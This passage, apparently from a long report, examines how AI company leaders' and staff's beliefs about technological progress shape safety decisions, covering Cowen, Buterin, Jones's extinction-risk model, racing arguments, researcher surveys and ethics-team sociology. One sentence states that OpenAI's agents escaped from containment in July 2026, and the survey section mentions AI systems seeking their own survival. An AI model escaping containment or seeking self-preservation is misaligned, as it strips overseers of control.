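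The blogger Scott Alexander called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is the argument that everything will be fine because the future is completely uncertain. Real uncertainty should reduce confidence that AI is safe. Some predictions are also much easier than others. An engineer in 1950 could not have predicted how nuclear power would change politics, but could have predicted that a particular reactor design would melt down. Safety teams mostly make the second kind of prediction, such as whether a model will help someone break into a network, and Cowen's example of the printing press isn't relevant to those.

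Cowen's worry about state power is more convincing. A government strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse that power, and people who propose such a government should count that risk against the idea. But if nobody can predict the effects of AI, it's hard to see how Cowen can be confident about the effects of regulating it.

### Buterin and defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin tried to avoid choosing between pushing technology forward and stopping it. Fortune (2023) described his 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths. He treats AI as different because it could produce minds more capable than human ones, and he takes the risk of extinction seriously.

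Buterin's proposal, defensive accelerationism or d/acc, is to sort technologies by whether they make it easier to attack or to defend. Vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims all help defenders, so he thinks people should develop them as fast as possible. He argues that where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, people can live safely without a powerful ruler to protect them. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic, and he opposes handing control of AI to one company or government for safety's sake. He doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to produce enough defensive technology on its own.

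D/acc can also justify slowing AI development. In January 2025 Buterin suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, in case AI became dangerous and people needed time to get ready.

The sorting works well for air filters but badly for general-purpose AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. Which group gains more depends on who gets the model first and how quickly repairs spread. The imaginary company whose safety team wants six more weeks could therefore apply d/acc by using that time to give the model only to people who maintain important software, then releasing it generally after they had fixed the flaws they found.

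### Jones's gamble

Cowen also complained in 2023 that people who feared AI had no formal model of the danger. That November, the Stanford economist Charles Jones published *The A.I. Dilemma*, which contained a model that partly answered this complaint. Jones (2023) takes the danger as given and asks how much of it would be worth accepting in return for faster growth.

In Jones's model, using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones acknowledges that he made up the risk figure. After T years of use, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and humanity's chance of having survived is e^(−0.01T). Society chooses the T that maximizes expected wellbeing, which is the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing of the survivors. To keep the calculation simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive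 at once.

The answer is to keep using AI as long as

g ≥ δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, society should carry on until v reaches 10. It does rise, because as people get richer, more consumption means less to them and staying alive means more.

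How quickly v rises with consumption depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Raising v from 6 to 10 then takes a 55-fold rise in consumption, or 40 years of growth at 10%. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so under these assumptions society should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

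When γ is 2, wellbeing under Jones's figures is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The 40-year gamble now gives 0.67 × 6.98, or about 4.7, which is worse than staying at 6. With γ at 1, the same growth and danger gave 0.67 × 10, or about 6.7, which is better than 6. The best choice when γ is 2 is to use AI for only 4.5 years, which makes people 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction.

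Doubling the yearly risk to 2% reverses the conclusion again. The ratio of growth to risk falls to 5, which is below the current value of life, so society should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Nobody can measure the risk from AI well enough to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%.

Jones then considers a case where society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI, and works out the largest risk worth taking. He also assumes that AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

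| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer life justifies a large one. This is because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of benefit, so neither becomes less valuable as people get richer. Andreessen's argument about lives is therefore much stronger than his argument about growth, if AI really would extend life that much.

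Economists usually put γ above 1, but they estimate it from individuals' choices. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of utility function, warns that applying it to extinction assumes humanity should gamble as one typical person would. Jones raises a related doubt about his own model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think the risk of extinction is much worse.

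The model also implies that rich people should be the most cautious. If γ is 2, someone who consumes 100 times the American average should accept 10% growth only if the yearly risk is below about one in 7,000. So a wish to consume more is a poor explanation for a billionaire's enthusiasm about AI, though a wish to live longer, gain power or help others could explain it.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, but a safety team usually wants something in between. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety research has reduced the risk, and his method gives a rough estimate of what waiting would cost. If the whole economy would otherwise grow by 10% a year, a six-week delay costs about 1.2% of consumption. If life is worth six times consumption, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 500. This estimate leaves out any lives that AI would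 have saved in those weeks. In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk could be worthwhile.

### Whether going faster is safer

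Jones assumes that humanity faces no risk of extinction if it leaves AI alone. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reject this assumption because dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. Their *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) argues that faster technological development can lower the total risk of catastrophe even when it raises the risk for a while.

If humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 2% if that takes 20 years and about 1% if it takes ten. If humanity stops at that stage, the risk recurs every year and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If later stages never become safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make things worse.

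The argument also depends on wealth. Poor societies accept dangers in order to grow but spend more on safety as they get richer, so risk may rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because the value of extra consumption then falls quickly enough that people will give some up for safety. In Jones's model, a γ above 1 also makes society refuse most gambles. The two papers' advice differs largely because Jones treats the danger as a result of using AI, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat it as something already present that wealth can reduce.

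In their worked example, today's risk is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Their result also requires all technologies to speed up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while protective tools and policies improve on a fixed timetable, and the chance of survival falls to zero. An AI company may speed up medicine as well as AI, but it can't speed up legislatures or safety researchers as much.

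Another condition is that the danger comes from having a technology rather than from developing it. Suppose instead that the yearly risk rises with the square of the speed of development. Going twice as fast then makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles. If the yearly risk rises only in proportion to speed, the total stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes speed more likely to help, but they call the overall effect ambiguous. Training a model whose abilities nobody can predict looks like a risk of development, so this case matters most to a frontier company.

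The result also depends on governments responding sensibly. In a comment reproduced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, who studies risks from AI, objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the paper treats policy as a single decision by the whole world, weighing consumption against danger. A company racing a rival keeps the revenue from an early release but shares the danger with everyone else, so it will take more risk than the world would choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. They add that their paper does not support Andreessen if he means safety rules should never become severe.

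Other people tend to drop these conditions when they repeat the argument. In Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, James Pethokoukis describes the 2024 paper and mentions Jones's more cautious view, but concludes that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all", although the paper is about slowing technology in general. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* argues that the growth rate with the least risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage from it on how faster growth can increase the risk of development, then tells executives that risk "is outrun".

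### Ties to AI companies

The founders of progress studies know many of the people who run AI companies. Collison says on his website that Mark Zuckerberg interviewed him and Cowen about their essay. In April 2025, Collison joined the board of Zuckerberg's company, Meta. Board members can question and sometimes block what managers do, but no public evidence shows that Collison changed how Meta tests or releases its models.

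Crawford's institute runs an annual Progress Conference and a fellowship for writers. Cowen interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the October 2025 conference. Earlier that year he interviewed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for his podcast. The interviews gave company leaders a friendly audience, and could have spread the companies' views within the movement as easily as the movement's views within the companies.

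Some of the money for progress studies comes from people who also fund AI safety research. In 2025 Collison helped finance a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long been among the largest funders of AI safety research. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also supported Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, as did two organisations from the effective altruism movement.

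Aschenbrenner is the clearest case of someone who moved from this circle into an AI company. Cowen gave him a grant when he was a teenager and publicised the first draft of his growth paper in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019). Cowen also commented on the 2024 version, according to its acknowledgements, so his influence on the research is well documented. In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, where he worked on keeping future AI systems under human control until the company dismissed him in 2024. He then started an investment firm that bets on the growth of AI, with Patrick Collison among its first backers. The firm gives him a financial interest in the conclusion that speed is safe, although he reached that conclusion years before he started it.

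No public evidence shows that OpenAI adopted Aschenbrenner's argument about growth. Pethokoukis points out that OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025 overlaps with the policies Aschenbrenner recommended after leaving the company, including faster permits for power plants and closer work with the government. But OpenAI needed the electricity and would have had reason to ask for faster permits even if Aschenbrenner had never worked there.

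## What leaders and staff of AI companies believe

Most leaders of the five companies formed their views on AI before progress studies or effective accelerationism had a name, and few fit neatly into either movement. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put reducing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and all three continued to build more powerful models.

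### Altman and Amodei

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote more about abundance in later essays. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and expected it to create great wealth, but warned that most people would end up worse off unless public policy changed. He proposed taxing companies and land to share the gains.

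Altman (2025) sounds more confident in three posts on his blog. In February he credited human innovation with "previously unimaginable levels of prosperity". He also wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields, is in one sense "just another tool". In June, in "The Gentle Singularity", he suggested that developers first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people want in the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Taken literally, this would require OpenAI to hold back its most powerful systems until it had solved alignment. But Altman also wrote that society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly", which is a reason to release a system and correct it afterwards.

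In September Altman wrote that 10 gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on earth. He reasoned that nobody would want to choose between the two, "so let's go build". He didn't mention safety in the post, and he called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue". He gave both a humanitarian and a commercial reason for building the data centres, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more to him.

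Altman's best-known remark about e/acc is a joke. Roose reports in *The Automation Race* that Altman told Beff Jezos on Twitter in 2023, "you cannot out-accelerate me". Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, describes Altman flirting with the movement's ideas in public while touring the world to warn politicians of "existential" danger. The joke suggests that he didn't mind a reputation for speed. It is weak evidence that he agreed with Verdon's theory, and none of his 2025 posts rely on thermodynamics.

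In "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of October 2024, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He writes that he had until then talked mostly about risks because he thought market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, while people could still change how likely the dangers were. Andreessen has nearly the same expectation of markets but concludes that nobody should interfere, whereas Amodei concludes that the dangers need more attention. Believing that the benefits will come by default can therefore be a reason for a company to work on safety rather than neglect it.

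Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis reads Altman's June essay partly as a reply to this warning. Altman concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects people to find new things to do.

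These essays are also a form of advertising. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews people in the AI industry, told the political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that she thinks the warnings about jobs were sincere. Her reason is that Altman and Amodei softened them once they needed to appeal to stock market investors. But she also told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in AI safety, that an executive who cares little about safety may pretend to care because the best researchers do. Leaders would have reason to soften the warnings before a share sale whether they had meant them or used them for recruitment, so the change of tone doesn't show whether the warnings were sincere.

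### Google, xAI and Meta

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, a goal that shows very strong faith in technical remedies. He can point to a benefit that AI has already delivered, since he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He still calls the risk of catastrophe non-negligible. In 2025 he told The Guardian that, given his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer, though this was easier to say after a rival had forced the pace.

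Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly believed that digital life was the natural next step in evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people left digital minds free. The physicist Max Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0* (2017) how Page argued this with Elon Musk at a party in California's wine country. When Musk worried about what would happen to humans, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. Musk has repeatedly cited the argument as a reason he helped found OpenAI. Published accounts disagree about the year, and Page has not publicly given his own version. The evidence for Page's belief therefore comes from Tegmark, who witnessed the argument, and Musk, who was Page's opponent in it. It doesn't show that Page's view affected anything Google did.

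Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014, and later put the chance that it ends humanity at 10 to 20%. In March 2023, the month he registered xAI, he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When xAI presented a new Grok model in July 2025, he expressed more curiosity than optimism, saying that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

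Meta's leaders were the least worried. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible". In a 2024 letter he argued that letting anyone download Meta's models would make AI safer, because more people could examine them. He also defended the policy on commercial grounds, saying he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's technology as it had depended on Apple's phones. By July 2025 he was more guarded and wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away.

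Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). His reasons are mostly technical. He argues that language models will not reach human intelligence, that intelligence doesn't make a machine want to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with jet engines. Someone could accept all of these arguments and still dislike most modern technology. LeCun's confidence is therefore a judgement about AI rather than about technology in general, and better evidence about AI could change it.

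### The claim that someone worse will build it

Altman, Amodei and Musk have all argued that AI will bring enormous benefits and real danger, and that someone less careful will build it if they don't. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is unusually strong evidence of what Altman believed because he wrote it privately to a future co-founder before they started the company. Musk said in July 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would build it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that careful developers should be at the frontier if powerful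 AI is coming anyway.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expresses a more modest view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. While working at Stripe, Patrick Collison's company, he ran a weekly reading group on the long-term future of AI. He decided the best use of his career would be to help AI go "slightly better than it would without me".

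The argument depends on what would happen without the company as well as on the company's good intentions. Suppose a careless developer would run a 10% risk of catastrophe by building advanced AI first, and a careful one would run a 5% risk. If the careful developer stays out and the careless one is certain to succeed, the risk is 10%. If the careful developer joins and has an even chance of building it first, the risk falls to 7.5%, so it should join.

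Small changes to these invented numbers reverse the answer. If the careless developer has a 30% chance of failing on its own, staying out carries a risk of only 7%. If competition makes both developers hurry and raises their risks to 8% and 13%, joining carries an average risk of 10.5%, which is higher than the risk of leaving the careless developer alone.

The assumption that somebody else will build advanced AI is fairly safe now, but it was much less safe when the companies began. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Google and Anthropic matched it within about a year. Sun, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind was running out of money in its early days because investors wouldn't back scientists who had no product or business plan. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund rescued it because he believed AGI was possible. Other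 people might have built a similar laboratory later, but if one investor's enthusiasm mattered that much, the timing of AI was not fixed in advance.

The companies also cannot all be more careful than their rivals. Altman and Musk distrusted Google and helped found OpenAI, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly over safety and founded Anthropic, and Musk set up xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each decision added a competitor. The companies' safety practices do seem to differ. In July 2025 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, graded Anthropic's at C+, OpenAI's at C, Google DeepMind's at C−, and xAI's and Meta's at D. If these grades are right, it matters which company develops the most powerful AI first. But the institute campaigns for slower development, and its highest grade was only a C+.

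*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition could make AI developers less careful. Several teams each choose how many precautions to skip in order to finish first. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, and so can enmity between them. The second result is uncomfortable because several founders of AI companies started them out of distrust for another company.

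In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that cared only about careful people building AGI first should be glad to keep this promise. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking it, even as Anthropic became a serious rival, although OpenAI could reply that the condition was never met.

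The rival that AI companies fear is now often Chinese. Truex complains that companies ask the American public to accept job losses and even a risk of extinction almost entirely because "somebody else will" build AI otherwise. One professor from China, whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), said Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications. This is one person's impression, and the founder of DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, has said that AGI is his goal. Still, it gives companies a reason to check what a rival is trying to build before using that rival to justify their own haste.

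The argument leaves open whether companies and governments could slow down together. In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was calling for a slowdown.

### What staff say off the record

Sun has heard the same argument from junior people. She interviews researchers at the frontier companies off the record, for about an hour each, about their broad views on AI. When she asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, almost all said they had no idea, because they expected AI to take many of the jobs such a person might want. In a New York Times essay quoted in RealClearMarkets' *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (2026), she wrote that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed". She also says it is not uncommon for researchers at the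 companies to believe there is something like a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

Sun then asks why these researchers build AI. The most common answer is the hope that AI, if it goes well, will cure diseases, make goods very cheap and free people from unpleasant work, which they think would be worth a few bad years. This motive is close to techno-optimism, since these researchers believe that technological progress eventually leads to longer and happier lives, whatever it disrupts along the way.

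Many researchers also give a determinist answer, which Sun summarises as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." An Anthropic employee may worry about AI but reason that Google, OpenAI and xAI would keep developing it if Anthropic stopped. They may hope to make the technology safer from inside, and may also want a share of the money.

That wish for money takes an unusual form in San Francisco, where young workers talk about a "permanent underclass", a future in which machines do nearly all work, wages collapse, and only people who already own capital can get ahead. Sun told 80,000 Hours that some of them had joined AI companies to avoid ending up in it, because company shares might be the last good way to become rich. These people took their jobs because they expect AI to go badly for most of humanity. A person's employer is therefore a poor guide to their beliefs about AI, since an optimist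 might take the same job to help cure cancer.

People may also adopt beliefs because of the jobs they already have. In Roose's account, Verdon said in 2023 that friends who worked on powerful technologies got depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", so he wanted an ideology in which engineers were heroes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described e/acc to Dodds as a "balm" for researchers who earn a great deal by automating other people's work. Hendrycks opposes the movement, but Verdon said much the same thing approvingly. If they're right, some researchers adopted accelerationism because it made them feel better about work they were already doing.

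A smaller number of people told Sun that they didn't much care whether humans stay in control. One man at a conference was less worried about what would happen to humans than that "the monkeys", meaning humans, "are still running the show". Another was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year. Their views resemble the one attributed to Page. Someone with such a view might have little reason to delay a system that threatened human control. Sun doesn't think the view is common within AI companies, and she doesn't say that either man works for one.

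Her interviews are better evidence of which motives exist than of how common they are. She has not published names, transcripts or a count of the company researchers she interviewed, and some of them were friends or acquaintances. Her *Times* essay drew on more than 50 interviews over two and a half months, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China*, but these included economists and policy experts. She also says that the "permanent underclass" is partly an edgy joke that most people don't take literally. Her promise of secrecy may have let researchers tell her more than they would have under their own names, since several people said they wished they could speak publicly about the risks but that their employers restricted what they could say.

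### Companies and universities

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the prospect of AI systems doing AI research. If such systems could design better successors, progress might become too fast for people to control. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

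Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Contrary to the stereotype of reckless companies, every participant from a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself and that the company encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about the worries and raise them unprompted. Academics had often thought less about the subject, and one said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

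Interviewees offered several explanations for why company researchers and academics view AI differently. Company researchers had watched AI improve quickly up close and seen earlier sceptical predictions fail. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI and worked in a culture that rewards criticism. Some interviewees added that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. An employee who talks about superhuman AI may therefore be well informed, self-selected, repeating what helps the company raise money, or all three.

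Open discussion of distant dangers, such as an intelligence explosion, is a good sign for safety culture, but it does not threaten revenue the way bad news about next month's product can. The interviewees were divided over "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. One frontier researcher argued that a fixed limit might be harmless to cross, so that "we may be actively harming ourselves" by banning further progress. Almost all the interviewees preferred rules that would make companies disclose more. Staff can take a danger seriously and still want clear evidence before anything stops their work, which is similar to the burden-of-proof rule that favoured the launch of *Challenger*.

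Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the researchers found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. People who worry about automated AI research were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it. The figure of 20 out of 25 shouldn't be read as an estimate for the industry.

### Surveys of people who work on AI

In larger surveys, too, the same people express both hope and fear about AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of that group also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

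To find out why experts disagree so much about this risk, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's average.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
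| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were far more worried than the other two groups. But the industry group disagreed most strongly with the statement that safety work wastes time, the survey statement closest to the accelerationist complaint. Industry respondents thought worries about catastrophe were exaggerated but still valued safety work, perhaps because they were thinking of ordinary failures, such as a model giving wrong answers.

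However, the published percentages imply that the groups had only about eight safety researchers and 14 people from industry, so replacing two or three respondents could have changed an average noticeably. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, so they were likely to be worried.

Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave respondents a short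 article to read, in most cases a warning about technology, and it barely changed their opinions, which counts against ignorance being the main cause of their scepticism.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the views of 76 AI practitioners, a mixture of academics and industry staff, with those of 212 members of the public, using answers collected in 2025. Only 33% of the practitioners and 10% of the public viewed AI's long-term impact on society favourably. A survey published in 2025 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had found much more optimism, with favourable answers from 56% of experts and 17% of the public.

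The two surveys sampled different people and asked different questions, so they don't show that practitioners' optimism collapsed between them. In 2024, Pew asked more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 US-based people who had written AI research about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Loakman and Lin's respondents were mostly European, and found the survey through university mailing lists, social media and a site where people swap surveys. They were asked how they "perceive the impact of AI on society to change long-term", with ten years as an example. Some could have read that as asking whether AI's impact will get better or worse rather than whether it will be good. Both surveys found practitioners more hopeful than the public, though about half of Loakman and Lin's practitioners expected the long-term impact to be negative.

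None of these surveys can replace a survey of staff at the five companies. A university researcher in Sheffield who studies language, for example, has no shares in OpenAI, has not seen its unreleased models and was not hired by people who expect superintelligence soon. Even an "industry" respondent may build software for a bank. The surveys could therefore overstate or understate how worried company staff are. Field's industry group leaned towards thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed regularly discussed such risks at work. All the answers also date from 2025 or earlier, and staff may have changed their minds after OpenAI's agents escaped from containment in July 2026.

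## What sociologists have found about belief and practice in technology companies

Since the 1990s, sociologists and historians have studied whether the beliefs of people in the technology industry change how they work, which surveys of AI researchers' beliefs can't show. They mostly studied companies that did not make frontier models. They have good evidence that certain beliefs are common in the industry and that ethics staff have little power over products, but less evidence that the beliefs cause this lack of power.

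### The Californian Ideology

"The Californian Ideology", a 1995 essay by the University of Westminster media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, described a creed popular among Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and in *Wired* magazine. The creed combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with a faith in free markets. Its followers expected computer networks to weaken governments and give individuals more power, whatever anyone decided. Someone who believes both that a technology will do good and that nobody can stop it has little reason to examine any particular product.

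Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired*, replied that the essay showed "profound ignorance of economics" and that European governments had spent tax money on one failed technology project after another. David Hudson, who broadly agreed with Barbrook and Cameron, made the more useful objection that they had treated the outlook of *Wired* as the outlook of the whole industry, where people held many ideologies. The essay was a polemic about published opinion and did not examine how any company made decisions.

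In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford University, used archives and interviews to follow the career of Stewart Brand. In 1968 Brand began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books for people setting up communes. Many of these people had given up on politics and hoped to change society with new ways of thinking and the right tools. Brand brought them together with computer engineers, and in 1985 he co-founded an early online forum, the WELL. Kevin Kelly, who had edited one of Brand's magazines, became the first executive editor of *Wired*. Turner could therefore show that ideas passed between people who knew and worked with each other, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two texts.

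Turner also found that communes without formal rules often ended up being led by their most charismatic members, with women doing the traditional housework. A technology company that prizes informality runs a similar risk, because an employee with no formal power to stop a project has to rely on charm. But Turner was explaining where the industry's ideals came from, and he doesn't examine how they affected decisions about products.

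### Three beliefs that limit ethics staff

In the late 2010s, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns, large technology companies began to make particular employees responsible for ethics. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call these employees "ethics owners", because companies call the person responsible for seeing a project through its "owner". They interviewed 17 people who either had this job or had made ethics a personal mission. All worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. The researchers also drew on their own fieldwork, including observation of ethics owners' meetings.

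The researchers found that three beliefs kept limiting what ethics owners could do. One was meritocracy, the assumption that people who have succeeded at something hard can be trusted with other hard things. Some companies therefore treated engineers as the best judges of whether a feared harm was technically realistic, so an engineer who thought it wasn't could dismiss the worry. The same assumption made it easy to ignore legislators who got technical details wrong. When something went wrong, it also let the company blame one person's judgement instead of the way it made decisions.

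Solutionism appeared even among the ethics owners, who often wanted toolkits and checklists. A management consultant told the researchers that a company would have no issue with its AI if it had curated its data properly and checked it for fairness. This is some of the best direct evidence that a belief about technology shapes safety work, because people whose job was to question the technology held that belief.

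The remaining belief is market fundamentalism, the idea that a free market will select the best solutions and spread them. Ethics owners felt they could propose only measures that didn't hurt revenue. One executive worried that a company which followed rules that did not yet exist would be "at a disadvantage". The executive may have been right. If customers will move to a faster rival, the pressure comes from competition, and managers with no faith in markets would feel it too. It is hard to tell from interviews whether the market punishes caution or managers only believe it does. The interviewees also said that companies tend to take up ethics only when they are confident of surviving, which suggests that money matters a good deal whatever managers believe.

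So only solutionism is plainly a belief about technology, as it was on Kroll and colleagues' list of conditions that precede disasters.

### From a reported harm to a checklist

Two later groups of researchers interviewed people in similar jobs. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) spoke to 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics in industry within the past three years. Together with *Owning Ethics*, these interviews suggest how a company can respond to a warning without deciding whether to sell the product.

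Imagine a company that makes face-recognition software for the police:

1. Someone reports that the software has led officers to stop innocent people, many of them black.
2. Engineers look for a part of the complaint they can measure. They find that the software makes more mistakes on dark-skinned faces, and they trace this to the training data.
3. The ethics team supplies a tool that measures the gap in error rates, and adds the measurement to a checklist. The engineers collect better data until the gap is small.
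4. The company ticks the item and releases the new version.

The company has made a real improvement, since the police will stop fewer innocent people by mistake. But it has not asked whether the police should scan crowds at all, and they may do so more often now that the software works well on everybody.

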